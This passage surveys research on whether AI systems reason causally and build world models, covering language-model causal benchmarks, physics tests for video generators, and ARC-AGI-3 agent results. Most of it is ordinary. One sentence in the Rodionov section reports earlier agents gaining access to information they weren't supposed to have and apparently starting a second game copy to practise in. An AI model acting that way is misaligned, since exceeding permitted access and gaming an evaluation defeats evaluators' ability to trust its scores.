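Researchers also test language models by asking them causal questions. One of the most popular tests is CLadder, a 2023 program that generates the questions. According to *RE-IMAGINE* (2025), the program takes a small diagram of causes and effects, chooses a question from one of Pearl's three levels and calculates the answer. It then uses a template to turn the diagram and question into English. In a question about the coffee factory, researchers might tell the model that a cup's fullness affects both the robot's speed and the risk of a spill, give it some percentages and ask whether going slowly makes a spill more likely.

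Current reasoning models regularly score over 90%, but *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (Clarke, Karn and colleagues, 2026) gives good reasons not to be impressed. For two of the ten types of question, a model can nearly always get the right answer by comparing two of the percentages in the text. That shortcut would fail with the factory recordings, where slow trips look more dangerous but aren't.

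Clarke and colleagues trained a simple statistical classifier on surface features of the questions, and it scored 87%. When they removed the causal diagram and the background information, which the questions are supposed to depend on, the accuracy of five leading language models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. When they deleted some or all of the percentages, making the answer impossible to calculate, the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance. In one question, changing "hard-working" to "working" changed GPT-5.2's answers from always right to almost always wrong.

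They suspect the models learned CLadder's patterns from copies of its questions online. On CounterBench, an independent test of counterfactual reasoning, every leading model they tried scored between 48.6% and 52.2%, about the same as guessing. The simple classifier scored 79%, so CounterBench also seems to contain shortcuts. Scores near chance would be a remarkable failure for models that can do research mathematics, and other researchers should repeat the test before anyone relies on these results.

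These results make a high score on CLadder poor evidence of causal reasoning, but they don't prove that language models are incapable of it. A student who lost the diagram would probably assume the usual causes and often be right.

### Knowing the rules and applying them

A language model can explain why the factory recordings are misleading and still make the same mistake in a new case. Researchers can test whether a model can apply a rule by changing the details of a problem while keeping its logic the same.

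*Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) describes rewriting the rules of simple games such as tic-tac-toe so that they sounded different but allowed exactly the same moves and outcomes. The language models played about as well as they did with the original rules, and often identified the original game in their written reasoning. They were doing more than matching familiar wording, although they may have used memorised strategies once they recognised the game.

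Language models seem to have more trouble when the facts are changed than when the wording is. *MemoReason* (2026) pairs real documents with fictitious ones that have the same structure and the same questions. Models did worse on the fictitious documents, whereas a model that reasoned only from the document would do equally well on both.

Language models have similar difficulties with questions about policy. In *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (2026), they answered 79.6% of 8,000 what-if questions correctly, including 98.7% of the easier form and 69.3% of the harder one. On harder questions with counter-intuitive answers, GPT-4.1 scored 43%, compared with 33% for guessing, while GPT-5.2 did much better.

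Open-ended questions are harder to mark. *The Illusion of What If* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) collects 220 of them, on subjects from planets to empires. One example is what would have happened if smartphones had never caught on. GPT-5.4 broke each answer into claims and causal links, checked whether the answer supported each link, and marked the answer against a list of requirements.

GPT-5.5 scored highest, with 64.6 out of 100, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 with 59.1. The most common fault in weak answers was a gap in the causal chain. Another fault, drifting from the premise (for example, by letting smartphones back into the story), appeared in 14.5% of GPT-5.5's weak answers and 30–39% of the other models'.

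The scores mostly measure how well an answer explains itself, so a score of 64.6 doesn't mean that a third of the predictions were wrong. Nobody knows exactly what would have happened without smartphones. The marker came from the same company as the top-scoring model, although its scores agreed fairly well with human markers' scores.

Language models can also be too reluctant to commit to an answer. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026) describes a test in which models labelled 100 counterfactual claims as valid, invalid or conditional on further information. GPT-5.2 chose "conditional" 92% of the time. It scored only 20% on the invalid claims, while the much older GPT-4 Turbo scored 75%. Many counterfactual questions have no single answer, as with the worlds A and B that no amount of data could tell apart. But a model that answers "conditional"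 to nearly everything is not distinguishing those questions from the ones that do have an answer.

### Mistakes on easy questions

Most of these tests used models that have since been replaced. The best evidence on basic errors in the latest models is *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a test by researchers at Google. It has 544 questions that most people can answer in about a minute, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The researchers built the test from questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong.

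The questions come in groups of four that test the same skill with different details. The best five of 18 models answered 96–98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also estimated how often a model would answer all four questions in a group correctly on four tries each, which takes 16 correct answers. The same five models averaged 85.8% on this measure, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%.

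Models rarely failed most of the questions in a group, as they should if they lacked the skill altogether. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon answered 93.8% of individual questions correctly on all four tries. If its failures were unrelated, it would get every question in a group right 77% of the time (0.938⁴), and the actual figure was 80.5%. Among the top 12 models, most groups with any failure had failures on only one question. Like the taxi network, which had a good map but lost track of its position, these models usually have the ability but don't use it reliably.

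About 73% of the wrong answers came from errors in visual perception, such as miscounting objects or misjudging which way an arrow points. More reasoning did little to fix these errors, because a model that has misread the picture reasons from wrong information. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high improved its 16-in-a-row score from 55% to 97.5% on maths and symbol puzzles, but only from 67% to 70% on vision.

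In another 8% of wrong answers, the model answered a familiar version of the question instead of the one it was given, or accepted a false premise. For example, it might give the textbook solution to a riddle even though the key condition has changed. Sceptics would expect these mistakes from a system that relies on shortcuts, but they are now a small share of the errors on a test designed to find them.

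The 73% figure needs context because 58% of the questions included a picture. Only eight of the 544 questions were about cause and effect, so the test provides very little evidence about causal reasoning. People answered about 91% of the original questions in each group correctly.

Perception matters less when the answer isn't visible. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) describes 522 tasks that require intuitive judgments about pictures, such as whether something would fit or what is out of sight. Perception errors accounted for 53% of the failures of 24 models, and errors in inferring something the picture didn't show accounted for 41%. When the tasks involved hidden things, the models most often failed to work out how many or how much there was. A robot has to make the same kind of estimate before it picks up an opaque cup of coffee.

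## Do video generators predict physical cause and effect?

A video generator has to show when spilled coffee leaves the cup and where it lands, details that a language model's output can leave out. The best generators now make videos of such events that look real, but that is weak evidence that they can predict them. A realistic video only has to show something that could happen, while planning requires predicting what would happen in a particular case.

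### Why realistic footage proves little

Suppose a video generator is given a picture of a moving car and asked for two videos, one in which the car brakes gently and one in which it brakes hard. If the generator has only learned what braking cars usually look like, it may produce two convincing videos in which the car stops at the same spot. Each video would look right on its own, but a planner that compared them would wrongly predict that braking harder makes no difference to where the car stops.

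A prompt can also include the outcome the model is supposed to predict. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) points out that if someone asks for a video of an apple falling from a tree, the apple may fall only because the fall was in the prompt.

Chen and Zhu distinguish errors in image quality, such as a blurred texture, from errors in the events shown, such as a glass that shatters before anything hits it. A sharp video can still contain the second kind.

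Researchers have three main ways to test a video generator's grasp of physics separately from its picture quality. They can compare generated motion with filmed or simulated motion, measure whether the model's predictions are worse for impossible events than for possible ones, or change one physical fact about a scene and check whether the generated video changes as it should.

### Comparing generated videos with real experiments

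Motamed and colleagues filmed 66 physical experiments from three angles for a test called Physics-IQ. The generator usually gets a single frame and a short description, and has to produce the next five seconds. *GEOPHYS* (2026) explains that in a domino experiment, the frame shows the first domino tipping but not yet touching the second. The researchers filmed every experiment twice because a real repeat never matches the first take exactly. A generator scores 100 if its video is as close to the first take as the second take is. In the original study, how real a generator's videos looked was barely related to how accurate they were.

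Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-IQ Verified*, checked the test itself and found that 69 of its 198 descriptions were unclear. One didn't say how fast a tennis ball was rolling towards a rubber duck, so a video in which the ball stopped short wasn't obviously wrong. Another 59 videos, some of them overlapping with the 69, contained motion that had nothing to do with the experiment. The researchers corrected these problems and tested six generators:

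| Generator | Overall score | Where things move | Where and when things move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok Imagine | 34.8 | 52.7 | 21.4 |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 33.4 | 47.1 | 26.9 |
| Wan 2.2 | 32.2 | 51.1 | 20.5 |
| Cosmos 3 Nano | 29.1 | 40.4 | 22.0 |
| Sora 2 | 26.5 | 37.3 | 27.0 |
| P-Video | 25.3 | 38.6 | 16.4 |

All six models were much better at putting motion in the right place than at putting it there at the right time. The closed models (Grok Imagine, Sora 2 and P-Video) had no clear advantage over the open ones.

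A low score can have causes other than bad physics. With the original descriptions, Sora 2 scored 40.6 in a single run in October 2025 but 15.7 in April 2026. Clearer instructions raised the April score to 26.5, largely because they stopped the camera from wandering. A video also loses points if it shows a different but physically possible outcome.

*World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (2026) measures quantities such as positions and angles in generated videos and checks whether they fit the relevant physical relationship. Its 40 tasks range from mechanics to surface tension. The eight generators tested produced smooth footage more reliably than footage that passed the physical tests.

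### Chains of events

*A Plausible Future Is Not a Causal Future* (Li, Xu and colleagues, October 2026) introduced CausalCascade, a test of longer chains of events. The researchers built 50 scenes in Blender, a 3D animation program that can simulate collisions. In one, a seesaw tips and two balls roll down it into a row of dominoes. In others, a ball drops through rows of pegs. The generator gets the first frame and a description of the objects, including their masses, and has to show what happens next.

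The researchers tested nine openly available generators. They measured the overlap between generated and simulated motion as the area where both videos show movement, divided by the area where either does. An overlap of 1 is a perfect match, and 0 is no match.

The average overlap was 0.194 when every place that anything moved during the video counted, but only 0.043 when the motion also had to happen at the right time. The best model, Wan2.2-I2V-A14B, scored 0.312 on the first measure and 0.080 on the second.

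This scoring is harsh. If a square sliding across the screen lags by half its own width, its overlap with the correct position is only a third, and if it lags by a full width, the overlap is zero. Physics-IQ scales its scores against a repeat of the experiment, but CausalCascade doesn't. Even an excellent model couldn't tell from one picture exactly how a ball will bounce off its tenth peg. But poor timing explains only part of the low scores. When the researchers shifted and stretched the videos in time to find the best match, the average rose only from 0.043 to 0.063.

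Giving the generators a description of the whole chain of events didn't help much either. Li and colleagues used an AI judge to answer questions about each video, such as whether one event led to another. The judge agreed with a human reviewer on 89 of 100 questions. On average, the videos matched the correct answer on 19% of the questions when the generator had only the starting conditions, and on 33% when it had the full description. The overlap at the right time rose only to 0.067. A generator that could draw physical events accurately but couldn't predict them should have improved far more.

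The mistakes were often very basic. In a close review of 90 videos, the first error in 84% was that an object or the scene changed in an impossible way, or that an expected event never happened. For example, Cosmos 3 Nano turned one ball falling through the pegs into several. It is hard to test whether a generator can predict what a ball will hit when it doesn't keep the number of balls constant.

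### Changing one fact

CausalCascade also includes 2,832 altered versions of its scenes. For each one, the researchers deleted, moved or resized a single object, or changed its mass, and reran the simulation. They picked 225 pairs of original and altered scenes in which the change had a clear effect, and had each generator make a video of both scenes.

They scored the pairs in two ways. The effect score measures whether the change added and removed the right motion:

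effect = (motion removed in both pairs + motion added in both pairs) / (motion removed in either pair + motion added in either pair)

"Both pairs" here means the simulated pair and the generated pair. A generator that ignores the change and makes the same video twice scores zero. The preservation score is the overlap for motion that the change should have left alone. The table shows the results for the nine generators:

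| Change to one object | Pairs | Average effect score | Best effect score | Average preservation score | Best preservation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 50 | 0.034 | 0.045 | 0.161 | 0.251 |
| Moved | 50 | 0.036 | 0.053 | 0.161 | 0.288 |
| Resized | 50 | 0.033 | 0.055 | 0.168 | 0.304 |
| Different mass | 75 | 0.028 | 0.036 | 0.163 | 0.268 |

Mass was the hardest change. Changing it doesn't alter the first frame, so the generator's only information about the change comes from the description, which gives the mass in kilograms. In one scene, changing a barrel's mass should have changed the side it settled on, but Wan2.2-I2V-A14B showed it rocking back and forth in almost the same way both times. Language may be part of the problem, since captions of ordinary videos seldom include an object's weight.

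The generators did almost as badly with visible changes as with hidden properties. When the researchers moved one domino, the simulated chain stopped before it reached a fork. In Wan2.2-I2V-A14B's videos, most of the dominoes beyond the fork fell anyway. Hidden properties therefore account for only a small part of these models' errors.

The effect scores don't prove that the generators ignore changes. A generator that gets the original scene badly wrong will also get the difference between the two scenes wrong, even if it responds to every change. Some generated pairs differed, but in irrelevant ways. For example, after the researchers deleted a support from under a platform, Cosmos 3 Nano added many extra balls.

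### How the strongest closed models do

CausalCascade didn't test any closed models, but Cai, Song and colleagues (2026) tested five in *What-If World*, along with four open ones. They took real frames from driving and robot-arm recordings and wrote 319 pairs of instructions. The two instructions in each pair differed in one physical detail and did not include the result. In one pair, a van drives alongside the camera car, which then either accelerates or brakes hard. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro judged the videos and agreed with human labels on 82% of decisions, about as often as people agreed with each other.

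Grok Imagine scored highest, with 51.7%, followed by Google's Veo 3.1 with 50.9%. The open models averaged 27.8%. These scores include easier checks, such as whether the background stayed the same in both videos. The two videos' endings differed in the right way in 45.1% of pairs for Grok Imagine, 44.8% for Veo 3.1, and 10.7–17.2% for the open models.

The closed models' lead is much larger on What-If World than on Physics-IQ, perhaps because What-If World also tests how well a model follows instructions. A model that doesn't show the car braking harder, for example, can't show what that would cause. In 49% of pairs, Grok Imagine showed two visibly different actions that matched the instructions, while no open model did so in more than about 25%.

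Accuracy also depended heavily on what was changed. The nine models got the right difference in outcome in 40% of pairs for changes to how hard or how far something moved, but in only 14% for changes to how slippery a surface was and 7.4% for changes to an object's mass. Cai and colleagues suggest that the models respond to what is visible rather than to hidden physical properties. Another possible reason is that the internet has a lot of footage of cars accelerating but very little of the same car braking on two different surfaces.

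Current generators seem able to show some direct and familiar effects of a change, but they usually get the effects further down the chain wrong. This may explain why the visible changes in CausalCascade were nearly as hard as the changes in mass. Accelerating a car has an immediate effect, whereas a displaced domino matters only through the collisions that follow.

Cai and colleagues stress that some failures can't be seen in a single video. HunyuanVideo 1.5 passed the physics check on 64% of individual videos but on only 12% of pairs. However, another of their results suggests that most failures can be seen in a single video. In the 314 cases where both videos passed every individual check, the outcome was also right about 92% of the time. The other 8% would still be dangerous for a planner, because it couldn't tell from either video that the comparison was wrong.

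### Surprise at impossible events

Researchers can also give AI models a version of the tests that psychologists use on babies. They show a model two nearly identical videos, one possible and one impossible, and measure how far the model's predictions are from each frame. This prediction error is called "surprise". A model passes if the impossible video produces the larger error, so guessing would score 50%.

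According to *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (2026), some impossible videos in IntPhys, an early version of the test, show an object going behind a screen and reappearing somewhere else. Others show two solid objects passing through each other.

JEPA models, which predict latent states instead of pixels, have done well on tests like these. *Predicting Sight and Sound for Audio-Visual Perception, World Modeling and Intuitive Physics* (2026) reports that video JEPAs develop an understanding of basic physics from video alone, while pixel generators and language models that can process video score close to chance.

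This supports LeCun's case against predicting pixels, although the measure may be biased in his favour. A pixel generator's error includes errors on details such as flickering shadows and moving leaves, which could easily hide the extra error when a ball vanishes.

*IntPhys 2* (2025) made the test harder by adding moving cameras and more varied scenes. It covers four principles: objects still exist when hidden, don't change into something else, move along continuous paths and don't pass through each other. *Embodied AI Agents* (2025) reports that AI models often did no better than guessing on the complex scenes, while people got nearly everything right. Success on simple scenes may therefore not carry over to realistic ones.

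A model with a perfect score for detecting impossible events, such as a cup passing through a table, may still be unable to predict many ordinary outcomes, including how far the cup will slide.

### Laws or familiar examples?

Unfamiliar situations are the best test of whether a video generator has learned the laws of motion or only copies similar examples. This test is hard to run on a commercial generator because outsiders seldom know what was in its training videos.

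Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, avoided this problem by training their own video generators on simulated videos of simple shapes moving and colliding in two dimensions. They therefore knew the physical laws behind every video and exactly which videos each generator was trained on.

As the models and training data grew, the generators' predictions became essentially perfect within the range of the training videos, and the generators got better at handling new combinations of familiar elements. But they failed outside that range, such as when a ball moves faster than any ball in training. Kang and colleagues call this behaviour "case-based" because the generators seemed to copy the most similar training example instead of applying a rule.

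Similarity depended most on colour, then size, then speed, then shape. A generator that had seen red balls and blue squares would therefore tend to treat a red square like a red ball. Matching by colour is a bad way to predict motion, because speed matters far more.

These were small models trained in 2024 on an artificial world, so we can't tell from them what a model trained on much of the internet's video has learned. With that much training data, fewer situations are new, so copying the closest example will work more often.

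Some evidence suggests that larger models do more than copy. In 2025, Wiedemer and colleagues reported that Google's Veo 3 could solve visual problems, including simple mazes, by generating a video of the solution, without special training for these tasks. *Can World Simulators Reason?* (2025) also credits Veo 3 with realistic physics. When asked for a basketball bouncing downstairs, Veo 3 can show the ball obeying gravity and squashing on impact.

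Veo 3 is good evidence that video generators can solve some new visual problems, but much weaker evidence that they can predict the effects of a physical change. Solving a maze is hard to explain as copying, because the model has to work out something about that particular maze. But mazes don't involve mass, friction or collisions, and a model may have learned to copy bouncing balls from online videos, where they are common. Veo 3's successor still got the outcome wrong in more than half of the What-If World pairs.

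### What might close the gap

Larger video generators are sometimes, but not always, more physically accurate. In CausalCascade, the larger of two Wan 2.2 models had about twice the overlap of the smaller one, or about three times when timing counted. But in What-If World, the largest open model, with 8.3 billion parameters, got the right outcome less often than the smallest, with about 2 billion. Kang and colleagues concluded that scale alone would not be enough for a generator to discover physical laws.

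Simulators can replay an event with one fact changed, and training on thousands of such pairs would at least reward a generator for accounting for the change. The generator might also learn how a stated mass affects a collision, because the simulator stores the mass of every object. But the generators in Kang and colleagues' study trained only on simulated video and still failed outside the range that video covered. Simulator data therefore looks most useful when people know in advance what the model will have to handle, as in a warehouse with a fixed set of boxes.

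Another approach leaves the generator unchanged and uses a second model to compare several generated videos and pick the most plausible one. *GEOPHYS* uses its measure of physical plausibility this way. When Rädsch and colleagues wrote their paper, the highest score on the original Physics-IQ was 62.6, from a method that used a latent world model to make a generator's videos more physically plausible. The best of their six generators scored about 35 on that version. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because some systems get three seconds of video, which shows how fast things are moving, instead of one frame. Still, it suggests that generators can produce better predictions than their first video. The second model can only choose among the videos it gets, though, and it has to be able to recognise the right one.

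The most ambitious proposals build physics into the model. *World Models* notes that current generators learn regularities, such as that objects generally fall, but are not constrained to obey physical laws. It suggests combining generators with simulation engines, so that the engine computes what happens and the generator renders it. An engine wouldn't turn one ball into several, and it would respond to every change in mass.

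The engine would still need a value for the mass. PIN-WM, a system that Chen and Zhu describe, includes the equations for rigid objects in its model and estimates the physical quantities in those equations as it learns. This should suit dominoes and seesaws. A cup of coffee would need different equations, and the model would have to detect from the picture that they were needed.

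## Can current systems work out an unfamiliar environment and plan in it?

Video generators are trained on plenty of footage of bouncing balls and braking cars. A harder test is whether a system can act in an environment its training didn't cover and work out the rules. In March 2026, the best language models scored below 1% on the leading test of this kind, but by December one had scored 100%.

### A game without instructions

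ARC-AGI-3 tests this ability with 135 handmade puzzle games. *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026), by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, says the games come with no instructions and no stated rules or goals. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells, each in one of 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo the last move or click on a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts.

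*OPINE-WORLD* (Courtis, Li and Sanner, 2026) describes one of the games, ft09. Clicking certain tiles changes them to the next colour in a fixed sequence. Other squares turn out to be keys, and each side of a key shows what colour the tile next to it should be. The player wins the level by making every tile match the keys. In later levels a click can also change nearby tiles, so the player has to revise a rule that used to work perfectly.

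*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes games that rely only on basic ideas about objects, geometry, physics and other agents. The designers left out letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go". The first level of each game is easy, but random play should almost never get through the later ones.

The test covers exploring, modelling, setting goals and planning. In ft09, the player has to try some clicks, work out the colour sequence, realise that the key squares define the goal, and choose which tiles to click. A language model that is good at following instructions could still fail at setting goals, because nobody tells it what to aim for.

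The score depends on the number of actions the player takes. For each level it completes,

level score = (actions a person needed / actions the AI needed)²

with a small bonus for beating the person. If the person needed 10 actions, an AI that needs 20 gets 25%, and one that needs 100 gets 1%. Later levels count for more, so the last level of a five-level game is worth a third of the total. Thinking costs nothing. An AI can compare a thousand plans before it moves, but it pays for every move it makes just to see what happens.

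The comparison with people is stricter than it sounds, because the "person" in the formula is roughly the median player among those who completed the level. People who got stuck don't lower the standard. Ten members of the public tried each game, and a game qualified if at least two of them finished it, so the foundation's statement that humans can solve every game means only that some people can.

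### From 0.5% to 100%

The first models tested on ARC-AGI-3 often recognized what a single action did but didn't work out the general rule. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, published in May, also found that models sometimes mistook a new game for a familiar one, or completed a level without learning anything they could use in the next.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did far better in September. It used fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of levels, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The foundation tested it with two harnesses, the software that gives a model observations and carries out its actions. The standard harness keeps only the notes the model saves between moves. The other, called a provider adapter, also preserves the model's reasoning and condenses long conversations. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the results that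 the foundation released on December 4.

| Model | Results reported in 2026 | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2% | – |

The scores from March to September come from a set of 55 games that the foundation doesn't publish, so the models are unlikely to have memorised the solutions. These games are also harder than the 25 public ones.

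Systems from outside the largest companies also improved. The foundation runs a competition in which entrants must work without internet access and on limited hardware. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won this year's ARC-AGI-3 track with 72.56%, although nobody won the $700,000 grand prize. Tufa Labs had won a 2025 preview competition with only 12.58%, using a network that learned which actions would change the picture.

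*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that reached a similar score, 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard. The system uses an open model and ran for nine hours on a single graphics card. It tests its guesses with short batches of actions and keeps files of the rules it has confirmed, the guesses it has ruled out and any scripts it might reuse.

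### Why memory matters so much

GPT-6 Astra scored 37 points more with the adapter than with the standard harness. OpenAI had noticed a similar problem in July, when it was puzzled by GPT-5.6 Sol's low scores. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traced the low scores to what the model could remember.

A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI两项改进让GPT-5.6 Sol在AI基准ARC-AGI-3上提分188%* (2026), describes how two changes by OpenAI raised Sol's score on the benchmark's public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. The official harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every move. Sol could see its past actions and some brief notes, but not the plan behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the old messages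 instead of deleting them. With these changes, Sol produced only a sixth as much output, and it completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first.

If you played ft09 by leaving yourself a note after each click and then forgetting everything else, you might write down that the top tile turned red but not that you had clicked it to find out whether the colours repeat. Your next click would be a fresh guess, even if you were capable of working out the sequence.

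GPT-6 Astra's results fit this explanation. With the standard harness, raising its reasoning effort from medium to maximum increased its score from 38.6% to 62.7%. With the adapter, it scored between 98.4% and 99.9% at every setting from medium upwards. The model seems to have used some of the extra reasoning to recover what it had already worked out.

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* adds that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even when its reasoning effort was set to "none". That setting should leave very little private reasoning to preserve, so much of the benefit probably comes from a fuller record of earlier moves and replies.

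Better memory can't explain all the progress since July. Sol had the same kind of help when it scored 38.3%, and that was on easier games. With the standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%. TNW rightly calls this the fair comparison, although many reports compare Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%.

The adapter scores are better evidence of what current systems can do than the standard harness scores, though the standard harness is useful for comparing models under the same conditions. A reasonable objection to counting the adapter scores is that a harness can contain a lot of human intelligence. *ARC-AGI-3* gives the example of Claude Opus 4.6, which went from 0% to 97.1% on one game with a harness that researchers had developed on a few public games, but stayed at 0% on another because the harness's strategy happened to suit only the first. The adapter, however, contains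 no advice about how to play and uses features that any developer can switch on. It lets the model remember the previous move, as a person taking the test does.

### Rules in shorthand

ARC Prize reports that Astra turned unfamiliar games into "compact symbolic world models". Astra wrote the games' mechanics as logical rules and invented a shorthand to track the state and plan its actions.

For ft09, such a rule might look like this (the notation is only an illustration):

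click(tile) → next_colour(tile), next_colour(tile above)

This one-line rule predicts the result of clicking on any tile, including tiles the player has never touched. A list of past clicks would be much longer and would not predict the result of the next one. The rule also lets the model plan with little computation. To predict the effect of three clicks, it can apply the rule three times instead of generating three grids of 4,096 cells each.

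A set of rules like this is a world model even under LeCun's narrow definition, because it predicts the next state from a state and an imagined action. Nobody trained Astra on the rules of these games, so it had to build the model while playing. That is strong evidence against the idea that language models can only repeat patterns from their training text. It is also a counterexample to LeCun's claim that "almost none" of today's agents can predict the outcomes of their actions, at least in environments as simple as these.

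The written rules may not fully explain how Astra chooses its moves. But an agent relying on trial and error would have needed far more actions than a person, and Astra usually needed fewer.

### World models written as programs

An agent can also write its world model as a computer program, then run the program to try out thousands of plans without using any actions in the real game. It can easily test the program by feeding in the actions it has already taken and checking whether the program reproduces what happened.

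OPINE-World, the system that Courtis and colleagues built, works in a loop:

1. It turns the grid into a list of objects, with their properties and relations.
2. It updates its notes in ordinary language, which can include guesses it isn't sure about.
3. It compares the program's predictions with everything it has seen so far, and rewrites the program if there is a mismatch.
4. It uses the program to search for a winning plan, or tries an informative action if it can't find one.

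A failed plan shows where the program that models the environment is wrong. This is a good way to repair the model, because the agent finds errors in the parts that matter for winning. It doesn't help if the model is missing something entirely. For example, an agent that has never pushed a certain button won't have a plan that uses it.

OPINE-World therefore keeps count of what each action has done to each type of object. Suppose it has clicked on blue tiles six times, and three turned red while three didn't change. These games contain no chance, so the tiles or their surroundings must differ in some way the agent has missed. It looks for the difference, such as whether the tile touches a wall, and splits the record accordingly. It then gives each group a priority:

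priority = 1 − (count of the most common result) / (1 + number of tries)

If all three tiles by a wall turned red, that group gets a score of 1 − 3/4 = 0.25. An action the agent has tried only once gets 0.5, so it is more useful to try again. An action that has had the same result all nine times gets 0.1.

With OPINE-World, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 78.4% on the public games and GPT-5.5 scored 84.3%. Courtis and colleagues report that the models scored 1.5% and 0.5%, respectively, without it. When the researchers removed OPINE-World's system for choosing informative actions, Opus 4.8's score fell to 58.2%, and it completed 12 games instead of 20.

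They then looked more closely at nine games where the two versions completed different numbers of levels. The full system discovered 920 distinct effects of actions, while the reduced version discovered 449 and repeated itself more often. The reduced version's programs still captured 96.4% of the effects it had seen, but it hadn't explored the right places. In one game, that kept it from completing any levels.

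Other systems that write programs have scored even higher on the public games. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues describe Schema, which scored 99% with two Claude models. That score is somewhat inflated, because Schema used the stronger model to replay games with low scores and kept the better result.

### Does the agent need the program?

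*Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026) tested whether writing a world model as code is what makes an agent good at unfamiliar games. Rodionov had built an agent that wrote such programs and wanted to know which parts of it helped.

He compared four versions on the 25 public games. One only had to describe the game in words. Another also had to maintain a working program. The third had regular instructions to simplify its program, and the fourth also had to check that the program reproduced every recorded frame exactly. The table shows their scores:

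| Model and reasoning effort | Words only | Program | Simplified program | Simplified and checked program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34% | 34% | 31% | 39% |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 41% | 45% | 53% | 54% |
| GPT-5.5, high | 59% | 51% | 58% | 66% |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 73% | 70% | 73% | 75% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 92% | – | – | 99% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum | 96% | – | – | 99% |

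A program without checks didn't reliably help, and it made GPT-5.5 perform worse. Rodionov suggests that maintaining the program took effort away from solving the game. The checked program always performed best, but it used about two to three times as much compute as the words-only version. Using a better AI model usually made more difference than adding or checking a program. At maximum effort, Sol completed all 183 levels with only a description in words, using 41% fewer total actions than the human baseline.

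The experiment shows that a capable agent doesn't need to maintain a complete simulator throughout the game. It may be enough to write down the important rules and calculate the difficult parts as they come up. This resembles the "just in time" theory of human planning, in which people add details to their mental picture only when they need them. The experiment doesn't show that code is useless, because the words-only agent could still write small programs.

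The results with Sol have an important weakness. OpenAI released the model after these 25 games became public, so its training data could have included solutions. Rodionov hid the games' names and blocked web searches, but Sol might still have recognised the pictures. These precautions were reasonable because, in his earlier experiments, one agent had gained access to information it wasn't supposed to have, and another had apparently started a second copy of the game to practise in. A second copy would give the agent a perfect world model without it having to learn one.

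Each version also played each game only once, so differences of a few points could be due to chance. Even the best design sometimes got stuck on a bad idea. In one run, which Rodionov excluded after a computer restarted, the agent used 1,008 actions on the first level of a game, which people finished in 61.

### Planning when the rules are known

Once an agent knows the rules, it still has to find a plan. Researchers have studied planning separately from learning the rules for decades, by giving a system a complete list of possible actions and their effects and asking it for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal.

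The classic example is Blocksworld, in which a hand moves one block at a time. Suppose block C is on block A, block B is on the table, and the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. Putting B on C first achieves half the goal but leaves A trapped under both blocks. The right first move is to put C on the table, which achieves neither half. The hand can then put B on C, and then A on B.

Early language models were bad at planning. GPT-4 solved only about a third of a standard set of Blocksworld problems. When researchers replaced the words with meaningless ones but kept the rules the same, language models solved fewer than 5%. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) found that OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems and 52.8% of the disguised ones. The ordinary problems were soon too easy to be a useful test,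 but the disguised ones showed that o1-preview still depended on familiar words.

*The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) compared GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 with LAMA on harder problems from a planning competition. LAMA is a conventional planning program that searches systematically for a solution and doesn't use the meanings of the names in a problem. GPT-5 solved about as many problems as LAMA. All three language models did worse when the researchers replaced the names with meaningless symbols, though the drop was smaller than in earlier models.

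A language model can write a planning program instead of doing the planning itself. Courtis and colleagues tested this on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can easily get one permanently stuck in a corner. They compared OPINE-World with an earlier system called WorldCoder, using a weaker model, GPT-6 Luna, in both. OPINE-World mastered the puzzles with three boxes, and its solutions were on average 4% longer than the shortest possible. WorldCoder couldn't master them, even with 24 hours of computing time for its search.

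WorldCoder also failed at a task that involved unlocking a door and picking up an object, because its planner had no heuristics for which moves to consider. Current models can write both an environment's rules and the heuristics for searching them. This works considerably better than asking the models for a plan in one go.

### Tasks that take a day

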